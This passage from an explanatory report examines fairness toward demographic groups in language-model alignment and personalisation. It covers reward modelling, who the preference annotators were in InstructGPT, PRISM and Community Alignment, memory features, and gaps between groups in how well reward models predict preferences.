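# Fairness across demographic groups when language models adapt to individuals: who is missing from alignment data, and how disparities are measured

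## How models are aligned, adapted to users and judged fair

Large language models, which underlie assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers turn these models into assistants through further training, part of which uses the judgements of people who compare answers and say which they prefer. Alignment is the work of fitting a model's behaviour to what people want. The people who compare answers are not representative of the people who later use the assistant, so it may suit some demographic groups (people who share an attribute such as age, gender, ethnicity, income or country) better than others.

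Assistants now also adjust to each user by storing facts from earlier conversations, reading a profile that the user has filled in, or training on that user's feedback. Personalisation is any change in a model's answers that depends on information about the individual user. It can make up for training data in which a group hardly appears, because the user supplies the missing information. It can also introduce unfairness, for instance when a system uses someone's name to guess what they want.

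### From people's choices to an assistant

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the standard recipe into three steps. Developers first train the raw model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies instead of continuing the text. Lambert shows the difference with an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without this training, gave the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through all three steps, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

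The next step is to collect preference data, which record which of several model answers a person preferred, and to fit a reward model to them. An annotator, who may be a paid worker or a volunteer, reads a prompt and usually two answers, then marks a choice on a scale that might run from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale but kept only which answer won for training, so the training data did not distinguish someone who found an answer insulting from someone who slightly preferred the alternative. The winning answer may also be bad or incorrect, because it only has to be preferred to the other one. The reward model is a language model modified to output a single score for how much people would like a given answer.

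In the last step, the assistant writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers limit how far the assistant can drift from its starting point because the score only approximates what people want, and optimizing too strongly for it trains the assistant to reproduce the score's errors.

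Direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, so it still matters who did the choosing. In other cases a language model compares the answers instead of a person. According to Lambert, academic work finds that such synthetic preferences perform about as well as human ones, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and outsiders do not know what mix of the two goes into the latest models. Representation is still a concern with machine feedback, because the results depend on whose preferences the judging model has learned.

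Annotators can also choose only among the answers they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one about how healing takes time. If the model that drafts the candidate answers almost never writes the religious version, annotators will rarely get to compare the two, and their choices won't reveal the preference, however carefully the developer recruits them.

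### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that goes by the names of Bradley and Terry:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂) are the reward model's scores for those answers. P is the probability that a person comparing the two will pick the first. The logistic function σ (sigma), defined as σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, P is 50%. If the first answer scores one point higher, P is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, P is about 88%.

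The developer fits the model by choosing the parameters that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Each comparison has a penalty, −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), and training lowers the average penalty. The penalty is about 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores two points lower, in which case the parameters shift to correct the error.

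Predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change the predictions, so a score of 7 means nothing by itself, and comparing such scores between people does not establish who is more satisfied.

The formula also has no term for the person who chose. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that the usual practice assumes everyone shares the same preferences, and merges the annotators' choices by majority vote or a similar rule before training. Suppose 100 annotators compare the two replies to the bereaved user, and 70 prefer the secular one. Under a majority vote, the pair enters the data once, as a win for the secular reply, and the other 30 choices are discarded. If the developer keeps all 100 choices, the fitted lead of the secular reply is log(70/30), or about 0.85 points. The model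 then correctly predicts that 30% of annotators prefer the other reply, but it still ranks the secular reply higher for every user, including those 30. This is pooled training, which fits one reward model or assistant for everyone without regard to who gave which preference. The obvious fix is to let the score depend on the user as well.

### Two routes to personalisation

A developer can personalise an assistant by changing what the model reads, or by changing numbers that the system has learned for that user.

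Commercial assistants mostly illustrate the first approach, in which the system adds text about the user to the prompt before the model answers. Some of that text is a profile, and some comes from user memory, the facts and past conversations that an assistant stores and uses when it answers the same user later. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have all adopted memory that lasts across sessions. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that seems likely to improve the response, and doesn't search the whole history every time.

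Developers decide what goes into memory, and their decisions have consequences for demographic groups. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that memory is on by default for individual plans, but Claude does not store health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics or gender identity unless the user opts in. This keeps some identity cues (anything in the model's input that suggests who the user is) out of later prompts, but a devout user who has not opted in has to mention their faith again whenever they want it taken into account. Claude still stores many other cues by default, such as the user's job and the people and places in their life.

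A few lines of instructions can determine how strongly the stored facts shape an answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes prompt templates for different strengths of personalisation. The ordinary template supplies the 20 memories most similar to the question and instructs the model to use them only where they help. The aggressive one instructs it to look for a connection every time, even on factual questions, and to drop a memory only if it is unrelated and including it would mislead. The prompt in *Tailored to you* (2026) contains either a summary of past conversations or the user's survey answers, with an instruction not to mention having them. Users then can't easily tell which parts of an answer come from the profile, so their complaints are probably a poor way to detect unfair treatment.

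The other approach is to learn parameters for each user from their history or feedback. A developer might train a separate reward model for every person, or attach a small set of personal parameters to a shared model. *Latent Personal Memory* (Das, Amballa and colleagues, 2026) uses personal parameters, compressing a user's history into a small table of numbers. A shared network converts the table into artificial "words" and places them in front of the question, while the main model stays unchanged. On one test of long conversations, this method matched the accuracy of LoRA, a common way to add trainable parameters to a model, with 120 times fewer trainable parameters. The design is somewhat between the two approaches, since the system learns the numbers but delivers them through the input.

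*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how each method of personalisation can fail. Prompts that state a user's race or gender can lead the model to produce stereotypes. A system that looks up stored facts depends on its search, which may match keywords but miss what the person needs, and it has few facts to search when the user is new. Training on individual feedback requires a lot of data from each person, and the model can learn accidental patterns in that data. If members of some group use an assistant less, or write in a way that the search handles badly, they will probably benefit less from personalisation, even though nobody designed it to exclude them.

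### What users say and what systems infer

Users state some preferences directly, for example by telling the system to always keep answers short or asking it to remember a nut allergy. The system infers others from behaviour, such as which answers users rated well, how often they rephrased a question, or how long they kept talking. Economists have long made the same distinction between stated and revealed preferences.

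A user's behaviour can conflict with their goals. Ziems and colleagues describe someone who is learning a new subject and keeps asking for direct answers. A system that adapts to this behaviour will give the answers, whereas one that adapts to the person's goal of learning might offer hints. It isn't obvious which respects the user more.

Whether a preference was stated or inferred matters a great deal for fairness between groups, because an inferred preference may be typical of the group the system has placed a user in without being the user's own. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) offer an argument against adapting to what a name suggests, which is that nobody can reliably tell a person's demographic attributes from their name. They acknowledge that adapting to likely group membership could serve users better on average in some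 contexts. That average would still include the users whose group was guessed wrongly.

### Four questions about fairness

Eloundou and colleagues use the term first-person fairness for fairness towards the user of a chatbot, as opposed to the people a system ranks or describes, such as job applicants. Even within that narrower subject, people use "fair" for at least four different things:

- whether a group is present in the preference data;
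- whether the reward model predicts the group's choices as well as it predicts other people's;
- whether members of the group get answers of equal quality;
- whether personalisation helps the group as much as it helps others.

A good result on one of these does not guarantee a good result on another. For example, a group can supply its full share of annotators and still be outvoted wherever its preferences differ from the majority's. Its annotators may also not have recorded their own preferences, since Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional annotators follow their detailed instructions or their own values. Conversely, a group that is missing from the data may lose little if its members want what everybody else wants.

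Prediction accuracy has to be measured separately for each user or group, because an average hides those for whom it is lowest. Dong and colleagues report accuracy per user for this reason. They also define minority users as those who agree with the majority's choice less than half the time, a group that may not match any demographic group. For example, a reward model could be equally accurate for men and women but inaccurate for a few people of both sexes who like blunt answers.

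A reward model can predict users' preferences accurately even when the assistant's answers are poor. For example, it may correctly predict which of two replies a speaker of a minority dialect would prefer, when both replies are poor because the assistant misread the question. Evaluators have to examine the answers themselves to find such failures.

Group gain is how much better a group is served with personalisation than without it. Suppose personalisation raises the share of answers that satisfy one group from 80% to 90%, and the share that satisfy another from 60% to 65%. The gains are 10 and 5 percentage points. Both groups are better off, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 25. Measurement cannot settle whether this counts as progress, because that depends on whether one cares more about the level each group reaches or the gap between them.

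### When a different answer is fair

Equal treatment can't simply mean identical answers, as the example of the bereaved user shows. A system serves religious and secular mourners better by giving each the reply they would want, because their faith or lack of it is relevant to what they are asking for. But when two users with the same job and experience ask what salary to request, their gender should make no difference, even if they have stated it openly. Gender has no bearing on what the work is worth, and a woman who is given a lower figure stands to lose money by following the advice.

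Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, observe that "discriminate" can mean to tell groups apart or to treat one of them unjustly, and that researchers often confuse the two. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models they reviewed, 32 treat ignoring group differences as the ideal. Their own tests include questions where the right answer depends on the group (the US military draft, for example, applies to men and not to women) and an equal number where it does not. One score measures how often a model distinguishes between groups when it should. Another measures what share of the distinctions it draws is warranted, so a model can't do well on both by treating groups differently everywhere.

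Models tend to do badly on such questions. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They made ten models decide whether the situation called for different treatment before answering, and this method scored best at drawing warranted distinctions in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since giving a model the correct first decision did not always improve its final answer. The tests also cover groups described in a question, so they don't show how a model treats the person asking.

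People disagree about whether automatic replies should adapt to the user. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, varied names, family roles, countries, dialect and writing style in short messages, and asked people which automatic replies they expected. Those who wanted replies to adapt cited social norms, cultural differences and the politeness of matching how someone writes. Those who wanted them to stay the same worried that the system would make false assumptions, thought adaptation was unnecessary or too hard for a machine to get right, or believed there is one proper way to write.

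Eloundou and colleagues deal with the disagreement by measuring several things separately. They check whether answers differ in quality, such as accuracy, and whether differences reinforce a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor when both asked the same question. They catalogue other differences without presuming that they do harm. Some cases remain hard to judge. A user who has said they love Asian food will welcome a recommendation for an Asian restaurant, but the same recommendation may well annoy a user if it was based only on their surname.

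## Records of who gives the feedback

A developer could find out whether a group is present in its preference data by counting the group's members among the people who supplied the data. Few developers have published such counts, and most published counts describe small teams or research datasets. These counts are still the most direct evidence of representation gaps, which are differences between a group's share of the people a model serves and its share of, or influence on, the data developers use to align the model.

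### Early annotator pools

The best-documented early pool of annotators worked on InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as White. By nationality, 22% of respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a university degree.

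This team of contractors doesn't quite fit the common complaint that Western raters decide how these models behave. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were also aligning the model to their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers also influenced the model by supplying about 80% of the prompts used to train the reward model. For most of the project, these customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI employees.

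Some evidence suggests that the choice of contractors made little difference. Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the fifth group's choices, slightly below the 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. However, all the contractors in the test came through the same two companies, so it is weak evidence about people those companies do not reach.

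OpenAI's earlier work on summaries used a more Western team of labellers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) wrote that the labellers should include members of the groups a model will affect, but reported that their own were more likely to be White and American, based on a survey that only 21 people answered.

Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness, published in 2022, came entirely from people in the United States. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of AI companies' documentation, reports that Anthropic hired workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and later on Upwork. It picked the most prolific Mechanical Turk workers and did not filter them by agreement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) notes that 28 people gave more than 80% of Anthropic's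 feedback. Nineteen of the 28 were White, one was Black and one was Hispanic, and nobody was 55 or older.

OpenAssistant, an open project from 2023, relied on some 13,000 volunteers instead of a paid team. About half of its data are in English, and much of the rest is in Spanish. Kirk and colleagues found that many of the words that set its prompts apart from those in other datasets came from software and machine learning. So even a much larger group may not be diverse if the volunteers are people already interested in the technology.

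### PRISM

PRISM was an attempt to widen participation. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Participants first described their background and values in a survey. Kirk and colleagues then asked them to hold six conversations with language models, on subjects they chose, and to rate the answers on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so the ratings are closer to people's own preferences than ratings from contractors following a company's instructions. A code links each rating to the participant's profile.

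The participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38, so counting birth countries overstates how global the sample is. For example, nineteen participants were born in Nigeria, nine in India and four in China, but none of the participants lived in any of those countries.

Kirk and colleagues wanted US and UK samples that matched the census on age, gender and ethnicity. They aimed for 300 people in each country, the smallest number for which Prolific guarantees a match. More people took part, 386 in the US and 341 in the UK, because cyberattacks interrupted some sessions and the platform gave away places whose original holders later came back. The match was imperfect, so the researchers drew smaller, rebalanced samples of 230 and 243 people. Even these had too many White people in the US and too few people over 65 in the UK. Samples of this size can't reproduce every combination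 of characteristics. For example, the target number of Black women aged 18 to 24 in one sample was 0.83, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to choose from.

Across the whole dataset, 65% of participants were White, 59% were native English speakers, and half were not religious. Thirty-one were Muslim and five were Hindu, far too few to learn what either group wants from an assistant.

### Community Alignment

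Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did more to cover languages other than English. Their Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them not in English, from 3,603 annotators in India, Brazil, the United States, Italy and France. These annotators are separate from the 15,000 people the polling company YouGov recruited for the same paper's opinion survey. Zhang and colleagues also varied the candidate answers so that annotators had real alternatives to choose from.

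Recruitment targeted the population of generative AI users in each country. This is reasonable for a company that wants to satisfy its users, but it leaves out non-users, some of whom may stay away because the assistants serve them badly.

Zhang and colleagues missed even this target at first, so they ran a second round of collection in autumn 2025 aimed at the groups they had too few people from. Afterwards the Indian annotators were still 69% male. The researchers then selected 2,215 people across the five countries who roughly match their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education as well, and they warn against treating this subset as fully representative.

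Ethnicity was hard even to define. France and Italy have little official data on it, so the French categories are immigrant and non-immigrant, and the Italian categories are Italian and foreign national. A French citizen whose grandparents came from Algeria would presumably count as a non-immigrant, so the data could look balanced while including few people with that background.

The table compares the four pools with the most detailed records. The percentages for Community Alignment combine its five countries.

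| Pool | People described | Where they are from | Aged 55 or over | No university degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 19 of about 40 | 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American | 5% | 11% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | 28 main contributors | All in the US | 0% | 18% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 26% in the US, 23% in the UK, 51% elsewhere | 20% | 41% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 33% in India, 20% in Brazil, 19% in the US, 15% in Italy, 14% in France | 8% | 19% |

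### Where groups drop out

Recruitment platforms limit who can give feedback, because researchers can't recruit people who never signed up, however carefully they divide places between regions. When Kirk and colleagues searched Prolific for people in Africa who spoke fluent English and lived in their country of birth, they found 6,584, all in South Africa. Technology excludes people too. PRISM did not work on mobile phones, which shut out anyone who could only get online by phone. In Community Alignment, annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by live video call, and many of their annotations arrived late or incomplete.

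Language requirements exclude more people, even from multilingual projects. PRISM required fluent English, and about 99% of its text is in English. Community Alignment collected preferences in Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian, but its instructions were in English, and annotators had to explain their choices in English so that the vendor's staff could check them. Someone who spoke only Hindi could not contribute preferences about answers in Hindi. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the English requirement also made it harder to find less-educated people outside the US.

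Pay probably affects who takes part, though none of these projects measured who turned the work down. PRISM paid everyone £9 an hour, which is worth much more in some countries than in others. The vendor for Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90, depending on country and education. A single rate probably attracts students more easily than surgeons, and a rate that rises with education gives educated people, who are already overrepresented, a stronger reason to join.

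Screening can remove people because of their opinions. Candidates for the InstructGPT labelling team marked which texts they found sensitive and ranked several sets of answers. Ouyang and colleagues compared the results with their own and set a rough pass mark of 75% agreement. A candidate who regularly took offence where the researchers saw none would have struggled to pass, although such people may be the ones to notice an insult to their own group. The researchers also wanted a team sensitive to different groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

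It is unclear how much this test narrowed the range of views. The screened contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, while other contractors who had not taken the test agreed on 77.3%. If screening had produced a like-minded team, the screened contractors would probably have agreed more often than the others.

Community Alignment screened annotators for effort instead. During training, about 9% of the tasks offered one relevant answer among irrelevant ones such as jokes and recipes, and annotators who failed two of these tests were removed. In all, Zhang and colleagues removed more than 350 people for failing several attention or quality checks. Attention tests are unlikely to exclude people for their beliefs, but judging the quality of written explanations is riskier because a thoughtful annotator with weak English may seem careless.

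Some views are lost after annotators give their feedback. To save money, OpenAI had a single contractor judge most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so nobody can see where a second person would have disagreed. Anthropic dropped every comparison where the annotator expressed only the weakest preference. Community Alignment keeps more of the disagreement, since at least ten people responded to each of 2,582 prompts. Training on the pooled data would still merge their choices, but researchers can check who disagreed.

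Finally, developers often discard the link between a choice and the person who made it. The InstructGPT survey was anonymous, so its answers can't be matched to anyone's rankings, and Anthropic's published dataset doesn't identify which annotator made which choice. Without that link, nobody can test whether a reward model predicts one group's choices as well as another's.

### What the large laboratories disclose

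Chalkidis looked for information about annotators in the public documentation of six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. His survey extends to September 2025 and includes GPT-5, Claude 4 and Llama 4. Nearly all the detail he found dates from 2022 and 2023.

OpenAI described the InstructGPT contractors, but one researcher found no further information about annotators for GPT-4 or later OpenAI models. In its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic states that it works with several "data work platforms", which engage and manage the workers. It lists the workers' tasks but not their ages, countries or ethnicities. For Gemini, Google wrote that it considers diversity of gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but did not make clear whether these include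 collecting preferences.

For Llama 2, Meta reported about 1.4 million human comparisons and described how it tested some of its annotators, but it did not report how many annotators there were or who they were. For Llama 4, it said only that it combined human data from vendors with data generated by models. Chalkidis found no information on how annotators were selected for Gemma or Qwen.

A company may know much more about its annotators than it publishes. But vendors do the hiring and may not pass on demographic details, so the company may also know less than one would expect. Meta's researchers have since published a full breakdown of the annotators for Community Alignment, in a paper dated February 2026, which shows that a large company can do this when it chooses to. But they built that dataset for research, and the breakdown doesn't show who rated answers for Llama 4.

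### Experts, users and written principles

Developers have also hired doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists, because paid generalists can't reliably evaluate an answer about drug interactions or tax law. Ouyang and colleagues generally told their contractors to skip tasks for which they lacked the expertise. Users want a profession's judgement on whether a dose is safe, but less obviously on how to break bad news or how much to defer to a patient's family. Specialists also have more education than most users, and a profession may be mostly male or mostly from a few countries, so hiring more of them can widen a representation gap while making the answers more accurate.

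Ratings inside a product, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, come from the assistant's users. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) argues that opening ChatGPT to the public greatly increased the diversity of people giving feedback, since users in 193 countries could now do so. The people who regularly rate responses may be a much narrower group than those who can. People who use an assistant every day have more chances to rate it than people who gave up after a bad first experience. Ratings also don't include demographic information, so the company may not know which groups its feedback comes from unless it asks or guesses.

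The third alternative is to write down principles and have a language model (the model judge) compare answers according to them. Anthropic calls this Constitutional AI and presents it as a way to make a model's values explicit instead of leaving them implicit in many people's choices. Whoever writes the principles supplies much of the judgement, and the model judge supplies the rest. Claude's early constitution drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included statements encouraging the model to consider non-Western perspectives.

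Written principles can help small groups because someone can add a sentence on behalf of people who would never win a majority vote among annotators. With Claude 3, Anthropic added a principle that encourages respect for disability rights, and Chalkidis thinks it most likely came from a study whose participants wanted AI systems to be adaptable for disabled people. But a principle such as respect for a group is vague, and a model judge may fill in the details with a stereotype of what that group wants. Members of the group can read the principle, but they do not see the millions of judgements the model makes when applying it.

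### A group's share and its influence

Even when a group isn't outvoted, its influence on the model can differ from its share of the annotators, because some people contribute more feedback than others. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249, so if a developer gives every comparison equal weight, the busiest annotator can have almost ten times as much influence as the median one. Annotators who write their own prompts also influence which subjects the data cover. In PRISM, older people talked more about elections and travel than younger people did, and women and non-binary people talked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did. Developers can correct for some of this by reweighting annotators, if they have kept a record of who gave the feedback.

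Kirk and colleagues simulated what happens when one group chooses the model. They drew random sets of people from the PRISM data, let each set pick its favourite of the 21 models by average rating, and then calculated how much other people liked that model. In the US sample, sets of 100 men tended to pick models that suited the whole population less well than those picked by sets of 100 people of all genders. Sets of 100 White people picked models that did slightly better for the whole population than those picked by representative sets, but worse for people who were not White, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-White panel.

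This is good evidence that the choice of raters can matter, although the simulated panels only picked between finished models. In real training, the raters' preferences change the model itself, so the effect on other groups could be larger or smaller. There was also a limit to how many people any panel's choice could please, since even the model that people in the US sample were most likely to choose was their favourite only 45% of the time when shown with others.

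Members of a group disagree with one another, so adding a few of them to a pool does not establish what the group wants. The people who sign up to give feedback may also not be typical of their group. In the US part of Community Alignment that Zhang and colleagues balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, 34% of annotators described themselves as left-leaning and about 15% as right-leaning. A pool can therefore include the right number of older people or Black Americans and still underrepresent the conservatives among them.

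## Comparisons of people's preferences with what models favour

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compares language models' answers to questions from American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) makes similar comparisons across countries.

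Zhang and colleagues point out that opinion polls do not measure what people want from a chatbot. For example, someone who goes to church every week may or may not want religion in a reply about grief. Models often express different values in a survey than in ordinary conversation. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a new survey in which people chose between answers to everyday requests.

### What 15,000 people chose

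YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries, the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the country's adults on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and picked one of four short answers to each.

Most answers differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and individual choice. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as autonomy, tolerance and environmental protection. These two dimensions had separated people's preferences particularly well in a smaller study,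 in which about 200 people per country could also write their own ideal answers.

Zhang and colleagues generated all the answers with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each request, they selected one answer from each end of a dimension and one balanced answer, then added the model's default answer. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's score on each dimension was the average score of their choices.

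Scores varied widely within every country but looked similar across countries. The same two dimensions separate countries on questions about God, abortion or national pride, but for everyday requests, knowing a user's country would barely help predict which answer they wanted.

Zhang and colleagues then collected 20 answers to each request from each of 21 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each one fell on, and agreed with the researchers' labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. They did so less in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

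The models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores. To calculate this, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% preferred more traditional or more survival-oriented answers than the models usually gave.

However, this calculation leaves out choices of the default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other three answers, so people had two options leaning that way and only one leaning the other way. Including them moves the scores towards self-expression, although many people in every country still fall on the survival side. The exclusion makes sense for measuring values, but it means that the 41% is not the share of people who are content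 with what models write.

Each score is also based on few choices. About 14 of a person's 20 requests concerned the two dimensions, so an American who picked the default at the average rate made only five or six non-default choices across both. Someone who made those choices at random could easily appear traditional or secular. Some of the variety between people is probably chance, and asking them the same questions twice would help show how much. The 41% also describes individuals, so it does not show which demographic groups the models serve badly.

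### Why diverse annotators are not enough

Recruiting more annotators with traditional values would not solve the problem if they rarely see an answer that reflects those values. Developers usually draft the candidate answers by running a model several times on the same prompt, with some randomness in its word choice. Zhang and colleagues examined sets of four such answers, usually the most that annotators see at once. They report that 60–80% of sets had no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Their average across models is above that range for traditional answers, which were missing from 85% of sets, while survival-oriented answers were missing from 70%.

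Drafting more answers is an inefficient way to obtain a traditional one. If a model writes a traditional answer with probability p, and the four answers are independent, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, or about 15% when p is 4%. At that rate, a developer would have to show annotators 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one. Making the model's word choice more random did not reliably widen the range of values expressed in its answers either.

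In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of answer makes a similar one less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this by telling a single model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". When a user said they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o ordinarily wrote four versions of "Of course! What's on your mind?" With the new instruction, its answers included a suggestion to spend five minutes on the task and a defence of slowing down. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither.

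Zhang and colleagues then tested whether models could learn these preferences from the PRISM data. They kept the prompts but replaced the participants with GPT-4o. In some runs it always picked the most traditional answer in a set, and in others the most survival-oriented, secular-rational or self-expressive one. A shortage of traditional annotators therefore cannot explain the results, because GPT-4o applied the same preference to all 5,463 training prompts.

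They measured success by how often the judge favoured the trained model's answers over the original model's, where 50% means no change. After training on PRISM's original answers, the rate was 53–59% for traditional values and 60–65% for survival values, depending on the training method and model size. With negatively correlated answers, it was 70–83% for traditional values and 74–88% for survival values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods fail to learn these preferences from PRISM. This slightly overstates the failure for survival values, but the choice of candidate answers made a large difference.

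They also tried putting ten preferred answers into the prompt instead of training on them, which resembles how an assistant uses memory. With negatively correlated answers, this method reached 77% and 86% for self-expression values in the two models they tested, but only 53% and 59% for traditional values and 43% and 53% for survival values. Results for secular-rational values also barely changed. So a few examples in a prompt may personalise an assistant much better for some users than for others.

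Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the case for negatively correlated sampling is weaker than the case against the usual method, because they tested this sampling on only these two dimensions. Negatively correlated sampling also relies on a model to write answers expressing values it seldom expresses by default, and those answers may be caricatures. Researchers can now check whether they are by using the choices people made in Community Alignment, which used the method to draft its answers.

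### How well reward models predict each group's choices

A reward model may predict some groups' choices less well than others', even when the answers are varied. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, tested nine publicly available reward models on PRISM participants' ratings. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the reward model gave a higher score to the answer the participant had rated higher. A group's agreement rate is the share of its pairs on which the model's scores matched the participant's preference. The gap for an attribute is the difference between the highest and lowest agreement rates among its groups.

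| Attribute | Range of gaps across the nine models, in percentage points | Models with a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 |

The gaps are widest for religion, partly because of how they are measured. Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates, which tends to be larger when there are more groups or when some groups are small, and PRISM includes only five Hindus. One model's 10.1-point gap between religions was not statistically significant, although another model's 4.4-point gap between age groups was. The evidence is more consistent for ethnicity, where all nine models showed a significant difference.

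Li and colleagues suggest that uneven recruitment of annotators caused these gaps. This is plausible, but the study did not test the explanation directly.

Li and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.33, compared with −6.94 for a Christian and −7.08 for a Muslim. Answers written as a non-binary person scored lower than those written as a man or a woman. These scores are weaker evidence than the PRISM ratings because they may reflect how GPT-4o portrays Muslims or non-binary people more than the views of real people.

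These role-played answers are also the basis of FaRM, short for Fair Reward Modeling, which Li and colleagues propose as a correction. FaRM adjusts a reward model to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − λ) × average of (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

a₁ and a₂ are answers to the same question from two groups that the original model scored differently, and r gives their scores. The second part penalises changes to the parameters θ from their original values θ₀. The model stays as it was if λ is 1, but if λ is 0 it can reach a perfect result by giving every answer the same score, which would make it useless.

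With intermediate values, FaRM reduced the average gap in agreement from 5.9 to 3.4 points in a small Gemma reward model, and from 5.5 to 3.1 in a small Llama one. The Llama model's score on a standard test of chat answers fell from 91.6 to 81.8, and its safety score fell from 92.7 to 87.5, though Li and colleagues call the loss in performance slight.

A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that anyone is better off. A reward model that ranked pairs of answers at random would match every group's preferences half the time, so it would have no gap. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups that the original models had predicted poorly and fell slightly for some others, so FaRM did not narrow the gap only by adding errors. Still, a reward model that gives religious and secular answers equal scores cannot reflect the clear preferences that a religious user and a secular user may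 each have.

### Opinions and stated identities

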